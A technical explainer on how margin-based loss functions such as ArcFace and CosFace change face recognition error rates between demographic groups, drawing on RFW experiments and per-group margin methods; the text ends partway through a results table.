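# How the choice of loss function shifts face recognition errors between demographic groups

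## How a face recognition system turns distances into matches and errors

Face recognition systems compare images of faces to judge whether they show the same person. Phones use them to unlock for their owner, border gates to check a traveller against a passport photograph, and police forces to search collections of images for a suspect. A system can wrongly match images of two different people, or fail to match two images of the same person. The rates of both errors often differ between demographic groups, such as women and men, or people born in different parts of the world.

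Differences in error rates between demographic groups may come partly from how developers train the model. Training adjusts a neural network until a chosen quantity, the loss function, becomes small, so the choice of loss function determines which outputs training favors. In face recognition, the network assigns each face image a position in a space of several hundred dimensions, and the system declares a match when two positions are close enough. A different loss function arranges faces differently in that space. Whether it also shifts errors from one group to another depends on how the system turns distances into decisions.

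### From image to decision

A detector finds the face, and the system crops the image around it. A neural network then turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents that image. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used crops of 112 by 112 pixels and embeddings of 512 numbers. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) describe the network as a generic extractor that developers train on photographs labelled by identity and that, in operation, mostly processes people who were not in the training set.

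The system next compares two embeddings. An embedding is easiest to picture as an arrow from the centre of a ball, and the usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

similarity(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length doesn't affect it, so every embedding can be scaled to length 1. The embeddings then lie on a hypersphere, the many-dimensional version of a ball's surface, and differ only in direction. The model's output geometry is the arrangement of embeddings on this hypersphere (how tightly each person's images cluster and how far apart different people are).

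In the last step, the system declares a match if the similarity score is at or above a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.32, two images match if the angle between their embeddings is about 71 degrees or less. A one-to-one check, such as a passport gate, makes this comparison once. A search compares one image, the probe, with a gallery of enrolled faces and returns those that meet the threshold. Some investigative searches use no threshold and instead return a fixed number of the closest candidates for a person to review.

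To measure errors, a tester needs pairs whose true answer is known. Two images of the same person form a mated pair, and images of two different people form a non-mated pair. The two error rates are then:

- false match rate (FMR): the share of non-mated pairs that score at or above the threshold
- false non-match rate (FNMR): the share of mated pairs that score below it

Some papers, including *Mitigating Gender Bias in Face Recognition Using the von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model* (Conti, Noiry and colleagues, 2022), call the false match rate (FMR) the "false acceptance rate" and the false non-match rate (FNMR) the "false rejection rate". Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so an operator chooses a threshold by weighing one error against the other. On a phone, a false non-match is a nuisance that a second attempt usually fixes, while a false match lets a stranger in. In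 a search for a suspect, a false match can lead to a false accusation.

Both rates depend on the threshold as well as the model, and the FMR also depends heavily on which strangers the tester pairs up. Two people of the same sex, age and origin tend to score higher than two people picked at random, so Grother and colleagues warn that random pairing understates the FMR a system would have in practice. They also stress that the vast majority of biometric systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody. With a fixed threshold, if a model gives one group's non-mated pairs higher scores, that group gets more false matches, and no later step corrects for this.

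### What the softmax loss rewards

Most face recognition models learn by classifying images by identity. During training, a final layer assigns each image to one of the identities in the training set, perhaps 85,000 of them. That layer stores one list of numbers, or weight vector, for each identity. After training, the developer discards the layer and keeps the network that produces embeddings.

The traditional loss for this task is the softmax loss. Write x for the embedding, Wⱼ for the weight vector of identity j and bⱼ for a constant. The layer gives identity j the score zⱼ = Wⱼ·x + bⱼ. If z is the score of the correct identity, the loss for one image is

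loss = −log( e^z / Σ e^zⱼ )

where the sum runs over all identities. The fraction is the probability that the layer assigns to the right answer, so the loss approaches zero as that probability approaches 1.

With the constant set to zero, the score equals |Wⱼ| |x| cos θⱼ, where θⱼ is the angle between the embedding and the weight vector. Training can therefore lower the loss by changing lengths as well as angles, but the comparison at test time ignores length. *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) points out that under the plain softmax loss, the embeddings of easy images grow much longer than those of hard ones, which makes up for poor angles, so training does less to improve them.

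Normalisation removes that escape. The developer fixes every weight vector and every embedding at length 1, so that the score becomes the cosine alone, and each weight vector becomes a direction on the hypersphere: the class centre of that identity. Write θ for the angle between an image and its own class centre, and θⱼ for its angle to a wrong one. The loss is now

loss = −log( e^(s·cos θ) / ( e^(s·cos θ) + Σ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) )

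with the sum running over the wrong identities.

The scale factor s must be large enough for training to work, because cosines never exceed 1. Suppose an image sits exactly on its own centre and at right angles to the other 84,999 centres. With s = 1, the layer gives the right identity a probability of e / (e + 84,999), about 0.00003, so the loss stays high even though the image is almost ideally placed. Wang and colleagues derive a lower bound for s, which is about 13.5 for 85,000 identities and a probability of 90% at the class centre. Deng and colleagues set s to 64.

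### Three ways to add a margin

Normalised softmax requires only that an image lie closer to its own identity's centre than to any other. Two images of different people can meet this requirement while lying close together, just either side of the halfway line between their centres. This may be good enough for sorting known identities, but it is a poor basis for comparing images of people who were not in the training data, because a threshold works well only if two images of one person are reliably closer than images of two people.

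A margin is a penalty on the term for the correct identity that makes the training task harder than correct classification requires. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) multiplies the angle, replacing cos θ with cos(mθ). CosFace subtracts from the cosine, giving cos θ − m, and ArcFace adds to the angle, giving cos(θ + m). All three lower the image's score for its own identity, so training has to bring the image closer to that identity's centre to compensate.

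In this example, an image lies 70 degrees from the nearest wrong centre. The table shows how close the image must come to its own centre before the right identity outscores the wrong one. It uses m = 4 from SphereFace and the best values of m that Deng and colleagues found for the other two losses. ArcFace's value, 0.5 radians, is about 28.6 degrees.

| Loss | Term for the right identity | Condition | Largest allowed angle when θⱼ = 70° |
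|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised softmax | cos θ | θ < θⱼ | 70° |
| SphereFace, m = 4 | cos(mθ) | θ < θⱼ / m | 17.5° |
| CosFace, m = 0.35 | cos θ − m | cos θ > cos θⱼ + m | 46.2° |
| ArcFace, m = 0.5 | cos(θ + m) | θ < θⱼ − m | 41.4° |

In the CosFace row, for example, the cosine of 70 degrees is 0.342. Adding the margin of 0.35 gives 0.692, which is the cosine of 46.2 degrees. At each of these limits, the right identity's score, with the margin applied, equals the wrong identity's. The loss is still well above zero there, so training keeps moving the image closer to the right identity.

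SphereFace's limit is far stricter than the other two, and the loss was hard to train with. SphereFace replaces cos(mθ) with a piecewise function at larger angles, because the cosine rises again once mθ passes 180 degrees, and adds some plain softmax loss to keep training from diverging. Deng and colleagues report that the softmax part then dominated training. Their version of SphereFace used m = 1.35, which loosens the limit in the example to 51.9 degrees, and it trained without trouble. They also wrote the three margins as a single term, cos(m₁θ + m₂) − m₃, so a developer can switch between them by changing three numbers.

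The losses also differ in whether they apply the same margin to everyone. SphereFace's margin is proportional to the angle, so it shrinks for identities whose centres lie close together. Wang and colleagues consider this a defect, since people who look alike are the ones a system most needs to separate. CosFace applies the same margin to everyone in the cosine, and ArcFace does so in the angle. But the same margin is harder to satisfy for people in a group whose class centres the network places close together. With m = 0.35, for example, even an image that lies exactly on its own centre meets CosFace's condition only if the nearest wrong centre is more than about 49.5 degrees away. Later losses, such as AdaFace and MagFace, vary the margin with image quality.

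Deng and colleagues found that replacing normalised softmax with ArcFace cut the mean angle between a test image and the centre of that person's images from 34.0 to 28.1 degrees. The change raised the mean angle between neighbouring people by only one degree.

### Concentration

The tightness of a cluster on the hypersphere has a standard measure. The von Mises-Fisher distribution is the counterpart on a sphere of the familiar bell curve, and *von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model-based Deep learning* (2017) applied it to face verification. Its density at a point x is

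f(x) = C(κ) · e^(κ μ·x)

where μ is the central direction, C(κ) is a constant that makes the total probability 1, and κ (kappa) is the concentration. At κ = 0 the points scatter evenly over the whole sphere. As κ grows they gather around μ. *KappaFace* (2022) estimates a separate concentration for every training identity, on the hypothesis that people with noisy or very varied photographs form looser clusters.

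This distribution also explains what the scale factor s does. Suppose all identities are equally common and each one's images follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution with the same κ. The probability that an image belongs to a given identity is then that identity's density divided by the sum of all the densities. The constants cancel, leaving the normalised softmax formula with κ in place of s. A developer who fixes one scale for all identities in effect assumes that everyone's images cluster equally tightly. Conti and colleagues start from this point when they give women and men different values of κ.

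When each person's images cluster tightly, mated pairs score high and the FNMR falls. But when a whole group clusters tightly in one region of the sphere, strangers within the group also score high against each other, and the FMR rises. The expected similarity of two independently drawn members of a group equals the squared length of the group's average embedding. For a group spread evenly around the sphere, both are 0. If the average embedding has length 0.2, strangers in the group have a mean similarity of 0.04, which is not negligible at the thresholds in actual use.

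### When these losses came into use

SphereFace appeared in April 2017. *NormFace*, also from 2017, studied normalisation during training and modified the softmax loss to optimise cosine similarity directly. CosFace and ArcFace followed in January 2018. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) also proposed an additive margin that month. According to *SphereFace Revived* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021), face recognition on the hypersphere had become a major focus of research by 2021, but unstable training had limited SphereFace's practical use. Conti and colleagues call normalisation and rescaling "now widely adopted".

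There is direct evidence that researchers reuse freely available models. Deng and colleagues released ArcFace's code, training data and trained models, with the code under the permissive MIT licence. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) ran their tests in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* on one of the released models. Conti and colleagues also built theirs on a trained ArcFace model. They class ArcFace among the foundation models that others adapt, and note that the adapted models inherit any biases along with the accuracy.

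NIST's 2019 tests don't show which loss function was used to train a commercial product. NIST's list of entrants identifies each algorithm by developer and version number, and NIST tests each one as a black box, measuring its scores and error rates without examining how it was trained. CosFace came from Tencent's AI laboratory, and ArcFace's first author worked at Imperial College London. A Tencent laboratory and Imperial both entered the 2019 tests, but that doesn't establish which losses their entries used. It is reasonable to expect a commercial system built after 2018 to use a margin loss, but an argument about a particular product needs a document that names the loss.

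### Two groups under one threshold

A small calculation shows how a change of geometry could shift errors between groups. Suppose the similarity scores of non-mated pairs are normally distributed within each of two groups, with a mean of 0 in group A, a mean of 0.04 in group B, and a standard deviation of 0.08 in both. These numbers are invented, but NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency's running summary of its current tests, attributes false match differences to the same mechanism, in which one group's score distribution sits higher than another's.

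If the threshold is 4 standard deviations above A's mean, at 0.32, A's FMR is the share of a normal distribution beyond that point, about 0.00003. (NIST uses the same figure to set each algorithm's threshold, but for the overall rate rather than the rate of one group.) The threshold is only 0.28, or 3.5 standard deviations, above B's mean, so B's FMR is about 0.00023. A shift of only half a standard deviation therefore gives B about seven times as many false matches.

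This difference is commonly measured in two ways, and one measure can rise while the other falls. The error ratio is the worst-served group's error rate divided by the best-served group's, here about 7. The error gap is the first rate minus the second, here 0.00020, or 20 extra false matches per 100,000 comparisons.

Suppose a new loss narrows both distributions to a standard deviation of 0.06 but leaves the shift at 0.04. The effect on each group's errors depends on how the operator resets the threshold.

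| Setting | Threshold | A's FMR | B's FMR | Error ratio | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old loss | 0.32 | 0.00003 | 0.00023 | 7 | 0.00020 |
| New loss, A's FMR held fixed | 0.24 | 0.00003 | 0.00043 | 14 | 0.00040 |
| New loss, overall FMR held fixed | 0.25 | 0.00002 | 0.00025 | 15 | 0.00023 |
| New loss, threshold unchanged | 0.32 | 0.00000005 | 0.0000015 | 32 | 0.0000015 |

If the operator holds A's FMR fixed, the threshold drops to 0.24. That is only 3.33 standard deviations above B's mean, so the ratio rises to about 14, and people in group B get nearly twice as many false matches as before. If the operator instead holds the overall rate fixed, with half the pairs from each group, the ratio rises just as much, but mostly because A's rate halves while B's hardly changes.

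If the threshold stays at 0.32, false matches become rare for everyone, and B's FMR falls more than a hundredfold. The gap between the groups' FMRs nearly disappears, but their ratio rises to 32. It would be arithmetically correct to say either that the new model is "four times less fair" or that it has nearly eliminated the difference. However, an operator would probably lower the threshold, since that would reduce false non-matches while adding few false matches.

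This result assumes that the shift stays the same. With A's FMR fixed, the ratio depends only on the shift measured in standard deviations, which is 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.5 under the old loss and 0.04 / 0.06 = 0.67 under the new one. If the new loss had also reduced the shift to 0.03, the ratio would have stayed at 7. So a loss that makes the scores of strangers less variable worsens the ratio only if it reduces the shift by a smaller proportion than the spread. Whether a margin does this has to be tested by experiment. The ratio also depends on how strict the threshold is. Under the old loss, a threshold 3 standard deviations above A's mean gives a ratio of 4.6 instead of 7. Real scores also may not follow a normal curve so far from the mean, where a slightly fatter tail can change an FMR severalfold.

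### Searching a gallery

A search multiplies the opportunities for a false match. Liu and colleagues describe it as a one-to-one check of the probe against every identity in the gallery. If the person searched for is not enrolled, and each of N comparisons has the same chance FMR of a false match, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

In a gallery of 1,000 faces, all from the searched person's own group, the old loss from the example gives a false match chance of about 3% for someone in group A and about 21% for someone in group B. Switching to the new loss while holding A's FMR fixed raises B's chance to 35%. In a gallery of 10,000, the old loss gives 27% for A and 90% for B. The ratio of B's chance to A's falls from about 7 to about 3 as the gallery grows, because no chance can exceed 100%, but the gap widens from about 18 to 63 percentage points.

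The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, but those in a single search are not, because they all use the same probe. Some faces resemble many others, so searches with them produce several false matches at once. This leaves fewer false matches for other searches, so the share of searches with at least one should be lower than the formula predicts. Drozdowski and colleagues tested the formula using ArcFace and about 13,000 people from MORPH, a research collection of face photographs. It somewhat overestimated the chance of a false match but very closely predicted the ratio between women and men.

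Real galleries mix groups, and Drozdowski and colleagues extend the formula by multiplying together a separate factor for each group enrolled. For a person from group x and a gallery with Nx faces from x and Ny from another group y, it becomes

1 − (1 − FMRxx)^Nx · (1 − FMRxy)^Ny

where FMRxx is the rate between strangers within the group and FMRxy the rate across the two groups. In their data, false matches across the sexes were about ten times rarer than within them. The mix of the gallery can therefore outweigh the model. Suppose the 1,000 faces are 900 from A and 100 from B, with a cross-group FMR of 0.000003. The chance of a false match is then 2.8% for a person from A and 2.6% for one from B, although B's one-to-one rate is still seven times higher. Drozdowski and colleagues observed the same kind of reversal. Women's one-to-one FMR was almost four times men's, yet in a gallery that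 was 90% male, men had more false matches than women.

The formula does not apply to some search engines. Grother and colleagues found several, including algorithms from Idemia and Toshiba, whose false positive rate barely changed with gallery size. That could not happen if they simply ran N separate checks against a fixed threshold. For these engines, a group's one-to-one FMR is a poor guide to its risk of false positives in a search, and NIST advises measuring the search directly.

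## Replacing plain softmax with a margin loss on the same training data

To see whether a margin shifts errors between groups, a researcher can train the same network on the same photographs several times, changing only the loss. Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, made this comparison as a baseline for their own method, which gives each demographic group its own margin. They trained a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network, separately with softmax, CosFace and ArcFace, and measured accuracy in four groups.

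### Test faces and training faces

Their test set was Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), which Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018) built from a large web collection of celebrity photographs and described in a paper of the same name. It holds about 10,000 images of 3,000 people in each of four groups, labelled Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African. The Indian and Asian labels come from nationalities listed in a public database. The Caucasian and African labels come from commercial software that estimates race from a face, with some manual checks where its estimates were uncertain. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) found a few people listed in more than one group.

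The usual RFW test uses 6,000 pairs per group, half mated and half non-mated, so a group's error rate is the average of its FMR and FNMR. Wang, Deng and colleagues chose difficult pairs so that good models wouldn't all score close to 100%. They report similar distributions of pose, age and gender across the groups, but *SensitiveLoss* (2020) notes that the African set has smaller age differences than the others, which may make its mated pairs easier.

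Wang and Deng also assembled two training sets and removed anyone who appears in RFW from both. BUPT-Globalface has 2 million images of 38,000 celebrities, with the four groups in roughly the same proportions as in the world's population. BUPT-Balancedface has 1.3 million images of 28,000 celebrities, 7,000 from each group. The original web collection yielded only about 2,000 Indians and 5,000 Asians, so they downloaded images of the rest through Google.

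They set the scale to 60 and the margin to 0.2 for CosFace and 0.3 for ArcFace, smaller than the margins of 0.35 and 0.5 that Deng and colleagues preferred. Their baseline appears to be plain softmax, since they use a separate name for normalised softmax elsewhere. If so, switching from softmax to ArcFace adds both normalisation and a margin, and these runs can't separate their effects.

### Two verdicts from one table

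The table converts their accuracies into error rates, in percent. The standard deviations and error ratios are the ones Wang and Deng report.

| Training set and loss | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Standard deviation | Error gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globalface, softmax | 4.38 | 8.03 | 9.15 | 10.02 | 2.48 | 5.64 | 2.29 |
| Globalface, CosFace | 3.37 | 5.32 | 6.50 | 7.83 | 1.90 | 4.46 | 2.33 |
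| Globalface, ArcFace | 2.63 | 4.32 | 5.45 | 6.13 | 1.53 | 3.50 | 2.33 |
| Balancedface, softmax | 5.82 | 7.18 | 8.77 | 8.58 | 1.38 | 2.95 | 1.51 |
| Balancedface, CosFace | 4.88 | 6.07 | 7.02 | 7.07 | 1.03 | 2.19 | 1.45 |
| Balancedface, ArcFace | 3.82 | 5.33 | 6.28 | 6.02 | 1.11 | 2.46 | 1.65 |

On Globalface, ArcFace cut the error rate by 40% for Caucasians, 39% for Africans, 40% for Asians and 46% for Indians. When every group's error rate shrinks by the same factor, the standard deviation and the gap shrink by that factor too, while the ratio stays the same. The results closely matched this pattern, with the standard deviation falling by 38% and the ratio moving from 2.29 to 2.33.

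Wang and Deng conclude that large margins "alleviate racial bias to some extent", and the standard deviation supports this. In 10,000 comparisons from each group, the African group had 564 more errors than the Caucasian group under softmax and 350 more under ArcFace. This can reasonably be called an improvement if the concern is how many people are wrongly matched or rejected. But an African pair was about 2.3 times as likely to produce an error as a Caucasian pair under both losses, so the margin left each group's share of the errors about the same.

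The drop in standard deviation is weak evidence about the loss itself, because anything that reduced all errors by 40%, such as more training images or a deeper network, would have produced the same drop. Showing that margins improve fairness beyond improving accuracy would require the worst-served groups to gain proportionally more than the others, and on Globalface they did not.

On Balancedface, ArcFace narrowed the gap between Asian and Caucasian error rates but raised their ratio. It cut the error rate by 2.5 percentage points for Asians and 2.0 for Caucasians. Because the Caucasian rate was lower to begin with, its reduction was proportionally larger, at 34% against 28% for Asians, and the ratio rose from 1.51 to 1.65. CosFace, trained on the same images, lowered both the gap and the ratio, but it made more errors than ArcFace in every group.

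If the 6,000 test pairs in each group are independent, the narrowing of the Globalface gap is about 3.5 standard errors, too large to put down to chance in the choice of pairs. On Balancedface, the gap and the ratio each changed by less than one standard error. The 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.3 to 1.7 with softmax and about 1.4 to 1.9 with ArcFace. Because both models were tested on the same pairs, the comparison is somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, but probably not precise enough to establish that the ratio rose.

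The training images affected the ratio more than the loss did. Moving from Globalface to Balancedface lowered the ratio from 2.29 to 1.51 under softmax and from 2.33 to 1.65 under ArcFace. It fell partly because the error rate for Caucasians rose under all three losses. In a separate experiment, Wang and Deng kept normalised softmax and 12,000 training identities fixed and raised the Caucasian share from 40% to 70%, which increased the ratio from 1.53 to 1.83.

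### What happened to the angles

Wang and Deng also measured the output geometry, using two more ResNet-34 models trained on CASIA-WebFace, one with softmax and one with ArcFace. CASIA-WebFace is an older set of about 10,000 celebrities, some 85% of them Caucasian. The researchers computed two average angles for each group, both on RFW and on a second test set of 500 people per group drawn from Globalface. The within-person angle is between an image and the centre of that person's images. The between-person angle is between one person's centre and the nearest other centre in the same group. The table shows the results in degrees for Caucasians and Asians, the two groups whose between-person angles differ most.

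| Angle and test set | Softmax: Caucasian | Softmax: Asian | Difference | ArcFace: Caucasian | ArcFace: Asian | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between people, RFW | 59.09 | 46.41 | 12.68 | 65.76 | 56.46 | 9.30 |
| Between people, second set | 62.67 | 46.17 | 16.50 | 67.72 | 55.34 | 12.38 |
| Within a person, RFW | 33.81 | 32.09 | −1.72 | 36.22 | 36.15 | −0.07 |
| Within a person, second set | 35.55 | 38.83 | 3.28 | 36.70 | 42.78 | 6.08 |

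The between-person angle affects false matches. Under softmax, an Asian person's nearest lookalike in RFW was 12.7 degrees closer than a Caucasian person's. ArcFace widened the angle in every group, but more for Asians than for Caucasians, which cut the difference to 9.3 degrees. In cosine similarity, the difference between the groups' typical lookalikes shrank from about 0.18 to 0.14. This should reduce the difference between the groups' false match rates at a single threshold. Whether it also lowers the ratio of those rates depends on how much scores vary around these averages, which the angles don't measure.

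The within-person angle affects false non-matches. In the second test set, Asian clusters were 3.3 degrees looser than Caucasian ones under softmax and 6.1 degrees looser under ArcFace. If a person's images scatter independently around their centre, the expected similarity between two images is roughly the squared cosine of the within-person angle. By that estimate, the average Asian mated pair scored about 0.06 below the average Caucasian one under softmax and 0.10 below under ArcFace. At any shared threshold near these scores, Asians would then be falsely rejected more often than Caucasians, and the gap would be wider under ArcFace. On RFW, however, the within-person difference nearly disappeared.

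So a margin loss could narrow the difference in false matches between groups while widening the difference in false non-matches, and an accuracy figure that averages the two error rates would hide this. But the widening appears in only one of the two test sets, and that set may be flawed.

A margin acts directly only on the people in the training set. Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, tested how far the resulting embedding geometry extends to other people. They trained 180 models, covering every combination of three networks, three margin losses (ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace), five training set sizes and four training lengths. Clusters were tighter for people in the training set than for people held out from the same collection. With 10,000 people in the training set and the longest training,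 the best of four measures of cluster shape ranked a random training person above a random unseen one at least 98% of the time. With 100,000, the figure dropped to between 64% and 73%, where 50% would be chance. The choice among the three margins barely mattered. The comparison has no plain softmax model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding a margin.

CASIA-WebFace has only about 10,000 identities, so models trained on it probably treat people in the training data very differently from new people. Wang, Deng and colleagues removed CASIA-WebFace's celebrities from RFW, but Wang and Deng describe no such check for the second test set. If some of its people were in the training data, most of them were probably Caucasian, and ArcFace would have kept their clusters tight. Consistent with this, ArcFace loosened Asian clusters by about 4 degrees in both test sets, but Caucasian clusters by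 2.4 degrees in RFW and only 1.2 in the second set. Overlap could therefore account for part of the widening, though nobody has shown that it does.

Surprisingly, the table also shows that ArcFace increased the within-person angle for every group in both test sets, whereas Deng and colleagues saw it fall by about 6 degrees. The results may differ because Deng and colleagues started from normalised softmax and Wang and Deng apparently did not. In Wang and Deng's runs, at least, ArcFace improved accuracy by moving different people's images further apart, not by drawing each person's images closer together.

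### A separate threshold for each group

RFW accuracy has a more basic weakness as a measure of fairness. Linghu and colleagues explain that the usual calculation picks a separate threshold for each group to maximise that group's accuracy. They call the results "overly optimistic" and strongly discourage the practice, because a deployed system normally applies one threshold to everybody.

In the two-group example from the previous section, strangers in group B scored 0.04 higher than strangers in group A. Suppose B's mated pairs also score 0.04 higher. Giving B its own threshold, 0.04 above A's, would then make the two groups' error rates identical. Accuracy calculated with separate thresholds would show no difference between the groups, even though their false match rates in actual use differ sevenfold.

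In *Consistent Instance False Positive Improves Fairness in Face Recognition*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-34 with ArcFace on Balancedface, much as Wang and Deng had, and tested it on RFW with a single threshold of 0.31 for all four groups. The standard deviation between groups was 7.6 for the false match rate and 0.97 for the false non-match rate. The groups therefore differed mostly in false matches, the kind of error that group-specific thresholds are best at hiding. These figures cover ArcFace alone, so they don't show whether plain softmax would have done better or worse.

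Which model is fairer can depend on which of the two measures is used. Linghu and colleagues trained ArcFace on Balancedface with a 50-layer and a 100-layer network. The deeper network lowered the standard deviation of accuracies from 0.93 to 0.67, but its error rates at a shared threshold were more unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all groups have the same error rate and 1 when a single group has all the errors, rose from 0.64 to 0.88 for false matches and from 0.13 to 0.16 for false non-matches.

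The false match coefficients that Linghu and colleagues report for RFW move in steps of about 0.06, as they would if there were only 11 false matches in total across the four groups. If so, a few pairs could account for the whole rise. But both of their coefficients also rose on two other test sets, so chance in RFW alone is not enough to explain the results. Wang and Deng's accuracy tables can't rule out that inequality at a shared threshold grew even as the standard deviation fell.

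### Repeat runs and other networks

Training starts from random values, so two runs with identical settings produce slightly different models. Wang and Deng report one result per setting, with no error bars. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 five times for each combination of loss and training data, using Balancedface images from one group at a time, and tested it on RFW. The error bars on group accuracies were between 0.2 and 0.7 percentage points for both softmax and ArcFace. Their models were much less accurate than Wang and Deng's, so Wang and Deng's results may have varied less. Still, a change of up to 0.4 points in either direction in the Caucasian error rate alone would have put the Balancedface ratio for ArcFace anywhere from 1.5 to 1.8.

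Several other papers allow the same comparison on RFW. In the table, each arrow points from the softmax result to the ArcFace result, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Experiment | Layers | People in the training data | Error gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Deng | 34 | 38,000, world proportions | 5.6 → 3.5 | 2.29 → 2.33 |
| Wang and Deng | 34 | 28,000, balanced | 3.0 → 2.5 | 1.51 → 1.65 |
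| Wang, Deng and colleagues | 34 | 10,000 Caucasian | 10.7 → 9.7 | 2.81 → 2.85 |
| Gwilliam and colleagues | 50 | 7,000 Caucasian | 16.9 → 17.6 | 2.15 → 2.61 |
| Gwilliam and colleagues | 50 | 7,000 African | 6.8 → 10.5 | 1.33 → 1.72 |
| Gwilliam and colleagues | 50 | 7,000 Asian | 11.8 → 13.2 | 1.39 → 1.47 |
| Gwilliam and colleagues | 50 | 7,000 Indian | 15.2 → 14.6 | 1.61 → 1.60 |

ArcFace lowered the error rate of every group in every row, and *Mis-classified Vector Guided Softmax Loss for Face Recognition* (2019) also found that margin losses outperformed softmax on all four RFW subsets. The effect on differences between groups is much less consistent. In three of the four experiments by Gwilliam and colleagues, ArcFace widened both the gap and the ratio. With African training faces, it cut the error rate by 31% for Africans but only 10% for Asians, and with Caucasian training faces,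 by 26% for Caucasians but only 10% for Africans. This suggests that a margin can reduce errors more for the group the network trains on, which would make an unbalanced training set more harmful.

However, Wang, Deng and colleagues also trained on Caucasian faces alone, and their error rates fell by similar proportions, 11% for Caucasian faces and 10% for African faces, so the ratio between the two hardly changed. Their training set had more people and their models were far more accurate, but neither paper tests whether these differences explain the disagreement.

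There is little evidence from deeper networks. *Exploring Racial Bias within Face Recognition via per-subject Adversarially-Enabled Data Augmentation* (Yucer, Akçay and colleagues, 2020) compared the three losses on a network of about 100 layers, trained on 300 people from each group. Here the margin losses improved both measures. The gap fell from 10.2 points under softmax to 6.0 under ArcFace and 4.9 under CosFace, and the ratio fell from 1.49 to 1.45 and 1.39. But 1,200 people is a tiny training set, and the softmax model was wrong on about a quarter of all pairs, so the results are weak evidence about a system ready for use. Linghu and colleagues, and Öztürk and Marcel, trained 100-layer models on far more people, but neither study included a softmax model for comparison with the margin losses.

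## Giving each demographic group its own margin

Applying the same margin to everyone cut errors in all four RFW groups, but on Globalface the African error rate was still about 2.3 times the Caucasian one. Wang and Deng concluded that groups with higher error rates need a larger margin. Their method, RL-RBN (reinforcement learning based race balance network), keeps the Caucasian margin fixed and adjusts the margins of the other three groups during training.

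### Why a larger margin might help

The margin determines how long an image keeps influencing the network during training. Suppose an image lies 40 degrees from its own class centre and 65 degrees from the nearest wrong one, under ArcFace with a scale of 60, and no other centre is close enough to matter. With a margin of 0.3 radians, the layer gives the wrong identity a probability of about 0.0008, so the image barely changes the network. With a margin of 0.5, that probability is 0.97. According to the gradient analysis in *KappaFace*, the force pushing a wrong centre away is proportional to this probability, so the larger margin keeps separating the two identities.

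The nearest wrong centre usually belongs to someone from the same group. A larger margin for Asian identities should therefore mostly separate them from one another, which would lower the false match rate for Asian people. This separation could be improved, since the three non-Caucasian groups had closer lookalikes than Caucasians did in Wang and Deng's measurements, even under ArcFace.

There are also reasons to doubt this approach. Separating people in the training set more clearly does not guarantee that the network will separate strangers more clearly. All groups share one network, so a change made for one can alter errors in the others. Wang and Deng found that blur and noise widened the gap between African and Caucasian accuracy, even after balanced training. If image quality causes part of the gap, a margin addresses that part only indirectly.

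### How RL-RBN chooses the margins

With ArcFace as the base loss, RL-RBN keeps the term cos(θ + 0.3) for Caucasian identities and uses cos(θ + m) for the others, where m depends on the group and changes during training. Reinforcement learning sets m. In this technique, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns which actions pay off in which situation. Wang and Deng define the three ingredients as follows:

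- **State:** the group (Indian, Asian or African), its current margin, and its separation gap. The separation gap is the absolute difference between the group and Caucasians in how similar a person's centre is, on average, to the nearest other centre in the same group.
- **Action:** keep the margin, raise it by one step or lower it by one step. With ArcFace the possible values are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.
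- **Reward:** the amount by which the action shrinks the sum of two gaps, the separation gap and the matching gap in how similar images are to their own person's centre.

Wang and Deng first trained a trial network on unbalanced data. They changed one group's margin, trained for one pass through the data, recorded the reward and the new state, and repeated this until they had covered every state. They sorted the separation gap into four levels, so three groups and four margins gave at most 48 states. A small second network learned from these records to predict the long-run reward of each action. It then adjusted the margins while the final recognition model trained, using distances measured on a separate set of 500 people per group. It raised the margin more often for Asians and Africans than for Indians, and more often when the separation gap was large.

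Because the reward uses absolute differences, it rises when the other groups catch up with Caucasians, but also when Caucasian faces become less well separated. Fixing the Caucasian margin does not prevent this, since all groups share one network.

### What each group gained or lost

The table shows RFW error rates in percent, with an arrow from the uniform loss to the group-specific margins. "Manual" is a simpler rule that Wang and Deng tested for comparison, which fixes each group's margin in inverse proportion to its number of images. The error ratios are Wang and Deng's, except for 1.81 and 1.10, which were recalculated because the published ratios do not match the accuracies.

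| Training set and base loss | Margins | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globalface, softmax | RL-RBN | 4.38 → 5.47 | 8.03 → 4.97 | 9.15 → 5.80 | 10.02 → 5.95 | 2.29 → 1.20 |
| Globalface, softmax | Manual | 4.38 → 6.50 | 8.03 → 5.50 | 9.15 → 9.94 | 10.02 → 6.57 | 2.29 → 1.81 |
| Globalface, CosFace | RL-RBN | 3.37 → 3.97 | 5.32 → 4.85 | 6.50 → 5.42 | 7.83 → 5.73 | 2.33 → 1.45 |
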